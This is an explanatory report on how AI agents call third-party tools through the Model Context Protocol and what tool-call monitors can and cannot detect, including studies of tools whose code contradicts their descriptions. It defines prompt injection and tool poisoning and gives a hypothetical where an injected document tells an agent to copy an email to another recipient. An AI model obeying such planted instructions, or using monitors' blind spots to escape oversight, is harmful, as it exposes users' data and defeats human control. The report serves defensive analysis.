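# Monitoring AI agents that act through third-party tools with unverified effects

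## How agents call third-party tools and what a monitor sees

An AI agent is an AI model, usually a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing and calling tools. A tool is a function the model can call to read data, analyse it or change something in the world, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Third parties, such as software companies and hobbyists, write many of these tools and often run them on their own machines. Anyone who supervises an agent therefore has to judge calls to programs that neither the user nor the agent's developer wrote.

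Agents increasingly use tools to act, not only to look things up. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) sorted 177,436 public tools into those for perception, reasoning and action. Action tools rose from 27% of use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Stein estimated use from download counts, so these figures reflect which tools people install, not how often agents call them.

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the most widely used open standard for connecting agents to tools. When applications and tools both implement MCP, developers don't have to write separate code for each pairing. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, released MCP in November 2024. Since December 2025 it has belonged to the Agentic AI Foundation, a vendor-neutral body under the Linux Foundation. By May 2026, the US National Security Agency was calling it "the de facto standard" in *Model Context Protocol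 (MCP)* (2026), a guide to the protocol's security problems.

Developers downloaded the MCP software kits, the libraries for building both ends of a connection, more than 700 million times in the 30 days to November 23, 2026. The figure for November 2025 was a little over 90 million (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, *Two Years of MCP Builders*, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated build systems fetch the same library repeatedly, but tool calls have also risen. *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026) reports that ChatGPT users made 98 times as many MCP tool calls in August 2026 as in January, though this ratio doesn't show the absolute number of calls.

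### The parties to a call

A tool server is a program that offers tools to agents and carries out their calls. The host is the application that the user runs, such as a chat program or a coding assistant. It contains a separate client for each server, which is the component that communicates with that server, so a host with five servers runs five clients. Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) point out in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* that many people also use "client" for the whole application.

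A monitor is a program, model or person that reviews an agent's tool calls and may allow them, block them or refer them to a human. MCP does not define this role, so developers add monitors themselves, for example inside the host or at a gateway, a machine that relays traffic between host and server. A monitor inside the host can also read the user's request and the earlier conversation, while one at a gateway may have only the traffic. The July 2026 revision of MCP made gateways easier to build by putting the tool's name in a header of each request to a remote server, where a gateway can check it without opening the message (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

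### One call from start to finish

The specification's own example, in Model Context Protocol's *Tools*, is a tool that reports the weather. The exchange begins when the client sends the server a request called `tools/list`. The server replies with a tool definition for each tool it offers. Stripped to its core, the definition of the weather tool looks like this:

```
name:         get_weather
description:  Get current weather information for a location
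inputSchema:  location (text, required) - "City name or zip code"
```

The name identifies the tool. The description is prose, and the server's author can put anything in it. The input schema formally specifies which arguments the tool accepts and their types, so software can reject malformed calls. A definition may also include a display title, icons, an output schema that fixes the form of the result, and annotations, which are hints about the tool's behaviour, such as whether it only reads data.

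Next, the host passes the definitions to the model along with the user's request. Suppose the user wants to know whether to take an umbrella in New York. The model reads the definitions, finds that `get_weather` fits, and fills in the argument. Anthropic's *MCP servers can now ship skills, run tasks, and more with Claude* (2026) describes names and descriptions as the model's source of information about what a server can do. According to the same announcement, servers can now also publish skills, which are written instructions for longer pieces of work. Skills give the server's author another channel for text, and they update whenever the server does.

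The client then sends a `tools/call` request with the name `get_weather` and the argument "New York". The server runs whatever code it has for that name and returns a result, here a few lines of text giving 72°F and partly cloudy skies. The client passes the result to the model, which either answers the user or makes another call. This loop may run hundreds of times in a long task.

A server that needs more input to finish a call can reply with a request for it, such as asking for a missing username or for confirmation that the user wants to delete a record. The client then repeats the call with the answer attached. These requests can be a useful safeguard when the server is honest, but they offer little protection against a dishonest one, because the server's author decides when they appear and how they are worded.

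A server may also add, remove or rewrite tools after a client first requests the tool list, and it should notify clients that have subscribed to such notices. Under the July 2026 specification, the list must not vary from one connection to another, or as a side effect of other requests on the connection. Compliance depends on the server's author, and a client can't detect a violation from a copy of the list it fetched earlier.

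### What reaches the monitor

For the weather call, the division between what a monitor can and cannot observe looks like this.

| Item | In the weather example | Reaches the monitor? |
|---|---|---|
| Name | `get_weather` | Yes |
| Description | One sentence about current weather | Yes |
| Input schema | One required text field, `location` | Yes |
| Arguments | "New York" | Yes |
| Result | 72°F, partly cloudy | Yes |
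| Code | Whatever the server runs for this name | No |
| Server's credentials | Perhaps a key to a forecasting service | No |
| Onward connections | Perhaps a forecaster, a database, an advertiser | No |

A monitor that keeps the full definition also has the optional parts, such as annotations, but these come from the same author as the description. Some monitors are placed where they see less than the table lists. For instance, a gateway that reads only headers gets the tool's name and perhaps a few arguments.

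The rows are missing because of how MCP divides the work. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) lists as a design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another, which protects the user's privacy. The host, in turn, cannot see what happens behind a server. In the page's diagram, each server has its own link to a resource (files, a database, an outside service), and none of those links passes through the host. The messages between client and server would be identical whether the weather server fetched its forecast from a public agency or from a company that keeps a record of every query.

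### Three settings

A monitor's operators can sometimes learn more about a tool than they can see in its calls. How much more depends on where the server runs and whether its author has published the code.

A server is easiest to inspect when the user runs it locally from readable code. The user installs a package, and the host starts it as a process on the same machine. A reviewer can read the package before installing it and observe the process while it runs. But *Exposed by Design* (2026), a security assessment of MCP servers, explains that a local server runs under the user's own identity and inherits access to the user's files and environment settings, which often include passwords and keys. Reading the code also may not show everything a tool does, because some packages do little except forward each call to a service that the author runs elsewhere. *Ads for Agents* (Pouryousef, Montazer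 and colleagues, 2026) attributed the advertising in 49 MCP packages to the packages' own operators. In 27 of these, the code itself added the paid element. The other 22 relayed links from the operator's backend, which the researchers could not inspect, so they relied mostly on the operators' own statements.

Users of a remote server connect to a copy running on the operator's machines, and a reviewer who has read the published code has no ordinary way to check that the running copy matches it. The operator may have deployed a different version, changed a setting or added a few lines. Even if the two match on the day of the review, they may not match a month later. The NSA warns that operators can often change what an approved server does, or which data it accesses, without triggering a new approval. In its example, someone deploys a weather server without restrictions, and someone later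 repurposes it to handle sensitive data about the same locations.

A reviewer cannot read the source code of a closed remote service. They have only the tool definitions, the operator's documentation and reputation, and the results of test calls.

Remote servers outnumber local ones. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues assembled a census from package registries, server directories, certificate records and other public traces. It contained 332,130 servers available only as remote services, 151,497 available only as local packages and 21,129 available as both. The last group is the closest match to servers with published code but an uncheckable deployment, although the census did not sort servers in quite this way and some operators publish source without a package. About 101,000 of the remote addresses answered an anonymous request and listed what they offered, including about 1.18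 million tools in total. The census did not measure traffic, which a few popular servers may dominate. For private data, the NSA recommends always preferring a local server.

### Effects, prompt injection and tool poisoning

An effect is any change a call makes, or any data it discloses, beyond the result the server returns to the agent. Even `get_weather` has one, since the operator learns that somebody asked about New York. Declared effects are those stated in the tool definition, and actual effects are those the tool produces when it runs. The effect ceiling is the most a call could do with the credentials, data and network access it has, regardless of the tool's description. A call to a local server with full access to the user's files has a high ceiling, even if the tool only ever reports the temperature.

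Two attacks exploit the fact that a model reads instructions and information as text in the same input. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page, an email or the result of a tool call, and the model follows them as though they came from the user. In tool poisoning, the attacker puts such instructions in a tool definition, where they steer the agent towards harmful actions. The model reads the definitions to choose a tool, so a poisoned definition can work even if the agent never calls that tool.

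### What the specification asks about human confirmation

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) was designed with the expectation that a person would often be watching. Its specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a tool call. Applications should make clear which tools the model can access, signal when a tool runs, and present confirmation prompts. Clients should ask for confirmation before sensitive operations, show the user the arguments before sending them so that private data does not leave unnoticed, and keep logs. Nearly all the provisions on human confirmation are marked SHOULD rather than MUST, which means they are strongly recommended but allow exceptions.

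Under the Model Context Protocol (MCP), clients MUST treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. The protocol's general principles also require hosts to obtain explicit consent before exposing a user's data to a server. But the protocol cannot make a host comply, and the NSA quotes MCP's documentation as acknowledging this. The specification also leaves the form of the interaction entirely to the developer.

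Majeed and colleagues examined 1,723 open-source applications that connect to MCP servers and found that 90.8% log at least some of the activity and 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off in advance. Only 37.2% require the user's approval before a tool runs. A fifth have neither an approval step nor an on-off list. NextChat, for example, sends the model's request straight to the tool and logs it, while ChatMCP shows a dialog box that blocks the call until the user allows or cancels it.

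These figures are shares of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub, not of users, and the big commercial products may well be stricter. The researchers used a language model to classify the code, and it was about 96% accurate on a random sample they checked by hand. But classification errors can't explain such a wide gap between the recommendation and common practice. When an application does ask the user for permission, the prompt can show only the tool's name, description and arguments, so the user has the same information as an automated monitor.

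## Why a tool call does not reveal its effects

Two tools can do different things and still look the same to a monitor. The monitor then has to treat them the same way, however well it reasons. This limits what reviewing tool calls can achieve.

### Two email servers with the same definition

Suppose two companies each run a remote server that offers a tool called `send_email`. Both publish this definition:

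```
name:         send_email
description:  Send an email to the given recipient
inputSchema:  to (text, required), subject (text, required),
              body (text, required)
```

Suppose an agent uses an email tool to send a quarterly summary to Alice. An honest server delivers the message and returns "Message sent". A copying server returns the same response after delivering the message and sending a copy to an address its operator controls. Something very similar happened in the 2025 Postmark case, when an email tool secretly copied every message to the tool's author while its interface stayed the same.

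The argument that no monitor can separate the two servers has three premises:

1. The monitor decides on the basis of what reaches it, which is the definition, the arguments, the result and whatever else it knows about the user's request.
2. For these two servers, all of that is identical.
3. A decision rule gives the same answer whenever it receives the same input.

The monitor must therefore treat the two servers alike. If it blocks `send_email`, users of the honest server lose a working email tool. If it allows `send_email`, the copying server gets its users' mail. Deciding at random doesn't help, because a monitor that blocks 30% of these calls will block 30% of the calls to each server.

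The argument also applies to a single server at two different times. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) points out that a tool can start forwarding data to an outside service while its name and accepted arguments stay the same. A monitor that rightly approved the tool before the change receives the same input afterward.

In practice, the monitor can prevent harm only by deciding before the call goes out, when there is no result to examine. Any clue in the result arrives after the copy has been sent.

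### The same limit in control theory

Engineers worked out a general form of this argument long before AI agents existed. In the 1980s, Ramadge and Wonham introduced supervisory control theory, in which a supervisor watches a machine or process and can disable some of the possible next events. In *On observability of discrete-event systems*, Lin and Wonham then studied supervisors that cannot see every event.

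*Supervisory Control with Event Forcing Under Partial Observation* (Tong and Cai, 2026) restates Lin and Wonham's condition. If two histories, *s* and *s′*, look the same to the supervisor, then any event that is acceptable after *s* and possible after *s′* must also be acceptable after *s′*. A supervisor that enforces exactly the desired behaviour exists only if this condition holds, along with a separate condition about which events the supervisor can disable.

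The email example fails the condition. Let *s* be the history in which the user connected the honest server, *s′* the history in which the user connected the copying server, and the event a call to `send_email`. The two histories look the same to the supervisor, and the call is possible after both but acceptable only after *s*. No supervisor can therefore permit the call in exactly the cases where it is harmless. The theorem covers every rule for getting from observations to decisions, so it applies to the most capable AI model as well as to a simple filter. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives a version of the theorem for agents' tool calls.

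Tong and Cai extend the theory to supervisors that can force an event, such as an emergency shutdown, before anything else happens. These supervisors must still make the same choice after histories that look the same. A monitor that could disconnect any server at any moment would still lack the information to choose which one.

### Do the premises hold in practice?

The premise that both servers produce identical results is the easiest to challenge, because results sometimes contain clues. In *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared tools' descriptions with their code and collected cases where the two disagree. Some of these mismatches would be obvious from the result. One tool was described as providing local weather forecasts but returned exchange rates. Another was supposed to repeat the user's message but also added a secret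 key from the server's settings to the reply.

Other cases would be much harder to notice. One tool was described as converting a "local" PDF file to text, but its code uploaded the file to an outside service. The user would get the converted text either way. Shi and colleagues also describe a weather tool that answers the query correctly but also saves the city in a usage history, updates a profile of the user and reports the query to an analytics service. The tool's description omits all of this, although the developer may have an ordinary purpose, such as personal recommendations.

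Such clues are more likely to expose a careless author than a dishonest one, since a dishonest author controls the result as well as the code. For example, a slow reply might suggest that a server is doing extra work, but the server can reply first and send the copy afterwards. Checking the result's format doesn't help either. The Model Context Protocol specification requires a server's structured results to match any output schema it has published, and recommends that clients check this, but an honest server and a dishonest one can both pass by returning the same "Message sent" result.

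If the server runs locally, a reviewer can read its code as well as its traffic. Shi and colleagues automated this with a program that collects a tool's main function and the functions it calls within the same project, up to three steps away, then asks a language model whether the code matches the tool's description. The program doesn't run the code. They judge that three steps cover most ordinary tools, but a developer could hide something four steps away or in an outside package. They also acknowledge that a tool's behaviour may depend on circumstances at run time and that a language model's verdicts are probabilistic.

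Code can also change after the review. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, describes servers that load part of their code from an outside source while running. Whoever controls that source can change what the tool does without changing the installed package that was reviewed. MCP has no built-in way for a client to check that a tool's implementation or behaviour has stayed the same since approval.

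Reviewing a remote server's published code does not verify the copy that is running, and tests from outside reveal little about that copy. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) probed 1,000 remote addresses from the official MCP registry in October 2026 and again in November to see which protocol versions each supported. Of the 422 that had answered only in the older form in October and still gave a usable answer in November, 27 had started to support the newer form too, including 16 under a single domain. The probes showed that the responses had changed, but not what software was running or who had changed it. An operator could also make an email tool secretly send copies of messages to someone else without changing the tool's responses.

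The monitor may also know the servers' reputations. If an established email company runs one server and an unknown developer runs the other, the monitor can use that difference to estimate how likely harm is before it examines the call. A server's record with one tool is also evidence about its other tools. Shi and colleagues found that 8% of servers accounted for 60% of the mismatches between description and code. But reputation doesn't help distinguish two servers with equally good records, and it becomes outdated when a trusted operator changes what a server does.

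Bayes' rule shows how reputation and clues combine:

```
odds of harm      odds of harm      chance of this view if harmful
after looking  =  before looking ×  --------------------------------
                                    chance of this view if harmless
```

Suppose, using invented numbers, that 0.5% of servers with a certain reputation copy their users' mail. If honest and copying servers are equally likely to return "Message sent", that reply leaves the probability that a server copies mail at 0.5%. If the monitor also notices a delay that is ten times as common among copying servers, the probability rises to about 4.8%. A clue is useful only if it is more common with one kind of server than with the other.

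### What a more capable monitor gains

A better monitor makes better use of the same information. It might detect the delay that a weaker one missed, or infer from the body of the email that it contains salary data and deserves extra care. These improvements will matter more as models improve.

Better questioning helps a language model more when it has more to read. Shi and colleagues tested ways of questioning a model about 400 tools whose code they had checked by hand. When they asked only whether a tool's description and code were consistent, the model found 47% of the mismatches. When they also asked the opposite question and had the model settle any disagreement between its two answers, it found 97%. Half of the sample were tools their program had already flagged, so the percentages would be different for an ordinary mix of tools. The model and the code were the same each time, and better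 questioning worked because the code contained the evidence.

If a `send_email` tool on a remote server also makes a copy of the message, the monitor's input contains no evidence of the copy, and no amount of reasoning can reveal it. A capable monitor can still recognise that its information is inadequate and take that into account.

### Three problems with different causes

Hidden effects are easy to confuse with other ways that an agent's email can go wrong. The differences matter because the remedies are different.

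An agent that intends harm might use an email tool that works as described to send a confidential file to an accomplice. The recipient and the contents then appear in the call's arguments, where a monitor might spot them. When the server secretly copies a message, the agent may be well-meaning and misled by the same tool description that misled the monitor. Training the agent to behave better, or checking its reasoning for bad intentions, does not change what the server does.

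Zhou and Zhang treat writing a correct policy and enforcing all of it as separate duties. In their example, a user permits an agent to send an approved summary to Alice, and the written policy records this correctly. But the system then issues a credential that permits sending any mail, so the mail service would accept a message to Bob even though it checks the credential correctly. The remedy is to include the limits on recipient and content in the final check. However, a server that also copies the message elsewhere would still pass that check, because the arguments name Alice and the content is the approved summary.

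Zhou and Zhang also imagine an injected instruction, in which a retrieved document asks the agent to send Bob a copy of its message to Alice. A trusted directory may tell the agent Alice's address, but the document has no authority to add another recipient. If the agent obeys the document, Bob's address appears in a call, and a monitor that knows the permitted recipients can block the message. By contrast, a copying server can disclose the message without giving the agent any instruction. Shi and colleagues make a similar distinction, and add that tool descriptions can be wrong without any attacker, for instance because a developer changed the code and forgot to update the description.

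### Deciding whether to allow a call

A monitor that can't tell the two servers apart can still weigh the stakes. Let *B* be the benefit of a harmless call, *L* the loss from a harmful one, and *p* the probability that the call is harmful, given everything the monitor knows. If blocking the call counts as zero, the monitor should allow it only if:

```
(1 − p) × B  >  p × L
```

The left side is the average gain from allowing the call, and the right side is the average loss. Subtracting the right from the left gives the expected value of allowing the call. The table gives this value for three illustrative cases, in arbitrary units. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real email tool.

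| Case | B | L | p | Expected value | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 1 | 1,000 | 0.5% | 0.995 − 5 = about −4 | Block |
| Smaller loss | 1 | 50 | 0.5% | 0.995 − 0.25 = about +0.75 | Allow |
| Lower probability | 1 | 1,000 | 0.05% | 0.9995 − 0.5 = about +0.5 | Allow |

In the first case, the monitor should block the call even though it is 99.5% likely to be harmless. The break-even probability of harm is *B* / (*B* + *L*), which is about 0.1% when the possible loss *L* is 1,000 times the benefit *B*, and about 2% when it is 50 times the benefit.

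The formula leaves out the harm done by blocking an urgent email. A message that the server copies still reaches Alice, so *L* should be the loss from copying minus the benefit of delivery. The formula also covers only one call at a time, whereas a server that copies messages would copy all of them. Expected losses add up over a series of calls even when the calls aren't independent. With the starting figures, sending 20 emails through the same server has an expected loss of 100, from a 0.5% chance of losing 20,000.

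Some organisations could not absorb a loss that large and would want a stricter rule than one based on the average loss. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) proposes such a rule for agents that act on stored information. The rule permits an action only if the expected loss is below a fixed threshold and no greater than the loss from abstaining, and if the probability of a loss above that threshold is small.

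Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *CASEL*, tested a related approach in simulation. They reason that two calls can have the same 20% chance of error but very different stakes, since an agent can repeat a failed search but can't undo an irreversible transfer. Their controller multiplies the probability of error by the severity of the consequences, then chooses whether to run the call, verify it, try it in a sandbox (an isolated environment) or ask a human. Harmful side effects occurred in 7% of simulated tasks, compared with 15% for a controller that ranked calls by uncertainty alone and had the same options and amount of computing. A simpler rule, which ranked calls by probability times severity, reduced this to 6% but sent 45% more calls to humans.

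These results support weighing consequences as well as uncertainty, but they rest on assumptions about how well each type of check works. Third-party tools add a further difficulty because the controller estimates severity partly from metadata, such as whether a tool can write data or transfer value. If a dishonest author supplied that metadata and nobody audited it, the controller would apply a correct formula to the wrong severity estimate, *L*.

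The monitor can also look for more information before it decides. *ToolGate* (2026) traces the standard rule to Howard (1966), who held that evidence is worth seeking only when the expected gain exceeds the resources needed to get it. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) makes the test more concrete with three questions: would more information change the decision, what resources would it take to get, and what could happen if the agent acted immediately?

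With the starting figures, the monitor blocks the call if there is no inspection, and gains nothing. A perfect inspection would let it allow the call in the 99.5% of cases where the call is harmless, so an inspection is worth up to 0.995, nearly the entire benefit of the email. If the possible loss is only 50, the monitor would allow the call even without an inspection, and a perfect inspection is worth the average loss it avoids, 0.25. Rereading the definition is worth nothing in either case because it can't change the decision.

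Asking a person to approve the call helps only if they have information the monitor lacks, for example that their own company runs the server or that the email discusses an unannounced merger. Model Context Protocol (2025) advised that users should understand what each tool does before authorising it, but a confirmation prompt gives them no more information than the monitor has.

### What each remedy changes

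The formula also helps to sort the proposed remedies, since they act on different parts of the problem.

Limiting permissions lowers *L*. If a tool can send a single message but can't read the rest of the mailbox, a dishonest server can steal less. This works even when the monitor doesn't know whether the server is honest, and in the example it is enough to change the decision from block to allow. But it can't reduce *L* to zero, because any tool that sends an email has to receive its text, so a copying server can always disclose at least that much. Tight limits may also lower *B* if they stop the tool from doing something useful.

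Provenance, meaning evidence of who produced a tool and whether it has changed since, lowers *p* when it points to a trustworthy source. In the example, a tenfold reduction is also enough to allow the call. Provenance does not reduce the loss if the trusted source turns out to be dishonest or an attacker takes it over. For example, a copying server may have a genuine digital signature.

Observing a tool as it runs gives the monitor more information, which may let it tell the two servers apart. *MCP-SandboxScan* (2026) runs tools in a sandbox and records their output, error messages, exit status and running time, along with signs that they would try to use the network. If the email tool runs locally, an attempt to contact an unexpected address could reveal the copy. If it runs on the operator's machines, the user's sandbox cannot record that attempt. Observation can prevent the harm only if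 it happens before the message is sent, either in a test or while the message is held back.

An author's declaration of what a tool will do helps only if someone catches false declarations or something prevents the tool from violating them. If both email servers add the sentence "Sends only to the named recipient", the monitor still sees the same thing for both. When developers first proposed annotations, MCP co-creator Justin Spahr-Summers asked how a client could use a flag that couldn't be trusted. Model Context Protocol (2026) acknowledges that a server can label a tool read-only and still delete the user's files, and recommends network controls or sandboxing wherever a guarantee is needed.

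Catching false declarations lowers *p*, the probability of harm. If 10,000 servers have the same declaration, and it is false for 50 of them, inspectors who find and remove 45 of those leave 5 among 9,955 servers, and *p* falls from 0.5% to about 0.05%. Preventing undeclared effects lowers *L*. If a firewall outside the server's control blocks every connection that the declaration doesn't list, whoever wrote a false declaration gains much less from it.

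Zhou and Zhang suggest a detailed form of declaration called an effect contract. It would list the resources a tool may access, the data it may send, who may receive the data, and the changes it may make to other systems. Software could then compare a call's possible effects with the user's policy before allowing it. Zhou and Zhang warn that if a contract leaves out an effect, checks based on it may miss unauthorised behaviour. They add that someone has to update the contract whenever the tool's behaviour changes.

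## How often descriptions and behaviour differ

A monitor's estimate of *p*, the probability that a call is harmful, should reflect how often tools behave differently from their descriptions. Where the code is public, researchers can measure this by comparing each tool's description with its code. The most detailed attempt is the June 2026 study by Shi and colleagues at Fudan University, which flagged about one tool in ten. Their accuracy check suggests the true rate in their collection is higher.

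### What counts as a mismatch

Shi and colleagues count a tool's name and input schema as part of its description, along with the prose, because the agent reads all three. They distinguish a tool's function, which is the task it performs, from its effects on its surroundings. A tool has a "description-code inconsistency" if at least one of these conditions holds:

```
1. claimed function ≠ actual function
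2. actual effects are not a subset of declared effects
```

A tool fails the first test if it does more or less than its description claims. It fails the second only if it does more, for example by deleting files without warning. A tool that warns of deletions but never deletes anything passes the second test.

Shi and colleagues divide mismatches into seven subtypes, four for functions and three for effects. They illustrate all seven with a tool that searches files.

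| Subtype | Description | What the code does |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared function | "Search local files by name" | Also searches cloud storage |
| Overclaimed function | "Search local and cloud files by name" | Searches local files only |
| Misclaimed function | "Search local files by name" | Deletes the file |
| Ambiguous function | "Process local files" | Searches by name |
| Resource overconsumption | "Search local files by name" | First builds an index of the whole disk |
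| State mutation | "Search local files by name" | First opens the folder's permissions to every user of the machine |
| Data leakage | "Search local files by name" | Also uploads the query to a remote server |

Some subtypes matter much more to a monitor than others. An overclaimed search mostly wastes a call, but a misclaimed one can destroy a file. Functions and effects are also hard to separate. For example, a tool that searches cloud storage without declaring it also discloses the file name to the storage provider.

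Some of the real cases are serious. One tool was described as requiring the user's explicit approval before sending an order to a trading exchange, but its code submitted the order directly. Another was described as running database queries "safely", but it ran any command it received and saved the changes. A monitor that relied on either description would have treated the tool as having a safeguard that didn't exist.

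### How the checker works

DCIChecker, the researchers' program, finds tools by recognising four common ways of registering them in Python. It extracts each tool's description and code, along with a list of sensitive operations, such as network requests and reads of environment settings, which may contain passwords.

A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then answers the two opposite questions: whether the code and description are consistent (the direct prompt) and whether they are inconsistent (the reverse prompt). Each answer includes a verdict, reasons and, if there is a mismatch, a subtype. If the two answers agree on everything, including the subtype, the program accepts them. If not, the model receives both sets of reasons in an arbitration prompt and must decide, separating real violations from trivial ones.

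On the 400 hand-checked tools, 96% of the direct prompt's flags were right, but it missed many mismatches. The reverse prompt missed none, but 21% of its flags were wrong. The full procedure detected 97% of mismatches, and 96% of its flags were right. It needed arbitration for 153 of the tools.

### What the study found

The program extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 Python servers, which an earlier study had collected from several MCP marketplaces.

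| Group | Tools | Share of all tools |
|---|---|---|
| No description | 2,170 | 11.3% |
| Description checked against code | 17,030 | 88.7% |
| Flagged as inconsistent | 1,907 | 9.93% |
| Flagged mainly for undeclared side effects | about 473 | 2.5% |

The flagged tools came from 775 servers, or 35% of the total. The chance that a user who connects a server gets at least one mismatched tool is therefore much higher than the rate per tool.

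Overclaiming was the most common subtype, at 35.4% of cases. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 473 tools. That is probably an undercount of the flagged tools with hidden effects, because the researchers assigned each case to one main subtype even when it fitted two. For example, they classed the exchange tool as both an overclaimed function and a state mutation.

A missing comment in the code explains the tools with no description. The Python software kit can build a tool's description from the comment that programmers often write at the top of a function. If the programmer skips it, the server publishes the tool with only its name and input schema.

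### Checking the headline accuracy

The 97% detection rate comes from a sample that doesn't resemble the full collection. The researchers randomly chose 200 tools that the program had flagged and 200 that it had not. Two researchers labelled each tool, and a third settled disagreements. They found that the program had wrongly flagged 8 of the flagged tools and missed 5 mismatches among the unflagged ones.

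Flagged tools make up half of that sample but only 11% of the tools the program checked. Each unflagged tool in the sample therefore represents about 76 others in the collection, while each flagged tool represents fewer than 10. As a result, the 97% figure gives far too little weight to the 5 misses. Applying each group's error rate to the whole group corrects for this.

| Step | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
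|---|---|---|---|
| Tools checked | 1,907 | 15,123 | 17,030 |
| Share inconsistent in the hand-labelled sample | 192/200 = 96% | 5/200 = 2.5% | – |
| Projected inconsistent tools | 1,831 | 378 | 2,209 |

An estimated 13% of the checked tools (2,209 of 17,030) have descriptions that don't match their behaviour. The program found 1,831 of these, a recall of about 83%. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, stays at 96%. About 23% of all 19,200 tools had either a faulty description or none.

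The projection assumes that both samples of 200 were random, as the researchers report, and that the human labels were correct. It is also based on only 5 missed cases. A 95% confidence interval for the rate of misses is about 0.8% to 5.7%, which would put the share of inconsistent tools between 11% and 16% and the program's recall between 68% and 94%.

Hand-labelling can't correct for behaviour in code that the program never collected. Of the 35,780 function calls at its three-step limit, only 4.7% led to more of the project's own code, while 43% led to outside libraries.

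### What existing scanners catch

Shi and colleagues tested four of the security scanners that developers already run on MCP servers, using the 197 mismatches in their hand-labelled sample. They also rebuilt MCPDiff, an earlier consistency checker described in *Don't believe everything you read* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

| Program | Purpose | Mismatches caught, out of 197 |
|---|---|---|
| DCIChecker | Comparing descriptions with code | 192 |
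| MCPDiff (rebuilt) | Comparing descriptions with code | 90 |
| Agent Scan | Security of agents and MCP servers | 50 |
| Bandit | Security flaws in Python code | 34 |
| MCP-Shield | Security of MCP servers | 21 |
| Semgrep | Flaws in code in many languages | 5 |

The comparison favours DCIChecker, because 192 of the 197 cases were sampled from tools it had flagged. A fairer test used 280 artificial mismatches, 40 of each subtype. DCIChecker caught 263 of these, MCPDiff 112 and Agent Scan 69. Bandit caught only 58, though these included 31 of the 40 data leaks.

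The four scanners look for dangerous code or suspicious text, but a description can be inaccurate without either. For example, a description may offer both local and cloud search when the tool searches only local files. A clean scan is therefore weak evidence that a description is accurate. Alerts can be unreliable too. *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains* (Afsar, 2026) reports that when people checked a sample of scanner alerts for *Rethinking MCP Security* (Chen et al., 2026), they confirmed fewer than half.

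### Two larger surveys

Li and colleagues applied MCPDiff to 10,240 servers and found substantial mismatches in 1,393 (13.6%). The similarity to the 13% calculated above is a coincidence, since that figure is a share of tools, not servers. The two studies also compared different texts. MCPDiff reads a project's README and manifest files, which introduce the software to people, whereas agents and monitors read the tool definitions. In one case from the MCPDiff study, the documentation for a brokerage service's server leaves out the functions for placing and cancelling orders. If the server offers those functions as tools, an agent will still see them in the tool list.

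MCPDiff also leaves out overclaiming, the most common subtype in the Fudan study. MCPDiff's results suggest that the worst mismatches are rarer in popular software. In 3.5% of servers with fewer than ten GitHub stars, Li and colleagues found that the documentation covered less than 40% of what the code did. None of the 19 servers with at least 10,000 stars had coverage that low, but 5 of them had a partial mismatch.

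Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Docs to Descriptions*, studied a wider range of description faults in 10,831 servers, which they had gathered from five public platforms by March 2025. They extracted pairs of descriptions and code, and had a small language model, GPT-4o mini, list the problems in each pair and sort them into 18 categories. The most common fault was a repeated tool name, with 7,894 cases. Four other categories concern whether the description matches what the tool does:

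| Fault | Cases |
|---|---|
| Wrong meaning given for a parameter | 3,449 |
| Behaviour in the code that the description omits | 931 |
| Side effects that the description omits | 773 |
| Behaviour in the description that the code lacks | 572 |

These counts are hard to turn into rates, because the paper treats them as numbers of servers in some places and of tools in others. They also come from a weaker model than the one in the Fudan study. Even so, wrong parameter meanings far outnumber missing side effects, so a monitor that uses the description to interpret a call's arguments may misunderstand what the agent has asked for.

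The same paper shows why server authors might put more care into a description than into the code. The researchers took ten groups of five real servers with equivalent functions and rewrote the descriptions of one server in each group to be accurate, complete and clear. GPT-4o mini chose the server with the rewritten descriptions for 72% of requests, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The rewritten descriptions were meant to be truthful, so the experiment doesn't show that exaggeration attracts more requests. But the model had no access to the code, so it could not have penalised a false claim.

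### How many servers run at all

All three studies examined code without running it, so their totals include tools that no agent could use. To gauge how common such tools might be, Afsar sampled servers from the official MCP registry in August 2026. Of the 24,135 servers then listed, 7,258 were active and installed locally from npm, the main package collection for JavaScript. He drew 400 of these at random and tried to start each one once, without repairing anything or supplying passwords.

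| Outcome | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Started and completed MCP's opening exchange | 195 | 48.8% |
| Failed to start | 150 | 37.5% |
| Needed credentials | 53 | 13.3% |
| Package unavailable | 2 | 0.5% |

A few of the failed servers might have worked on a second attempt, and those that needed credentials may work well for their real users. Even so, more than a third of the sample was apparently dead. Afsar also tested a hand-picked set of 24 well-known servers, of which 16 started. That set is too small for a precise comparison, but the result fits his argument that hand-picked samples make the ecosystem look healthier than it is. Chen and colleagues used AI agents to repair broken servers before testing them, and got 37,288 of the 64,611 servers they collected running. Their sample is useful for finding security flaws but not for estimating how many servers work as published.

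The way the tools were sampled makes it harder to apply the 13% figure to tools in actual use. Suppose only half of the tools in the Fudan collection belong to servers that start. The mismatch rate among those working tools could then be anywhere from zero, if all the mismatches were in the other half, to 26%, if none were. The true rate is probably well inside that range, but nobody has run the Fudan servers to find out. An estimate for real use would also have to weight each tool by how often agents call it.

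Even the share of tools with no description varies between samples, from 11.3% in the Fudan collection to about 0.3% (7 of 2,766) in Afsar's working servers. The samples differ in programming language, date and whether the servers had to run, so the cause of the gap is unclear. Afsar found no serious formal errors in any of the 2,766 input schemas. Software can check a schema's format, but MCP has no equivalent check on whether a tool's description is true.

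### Mostly carelessness

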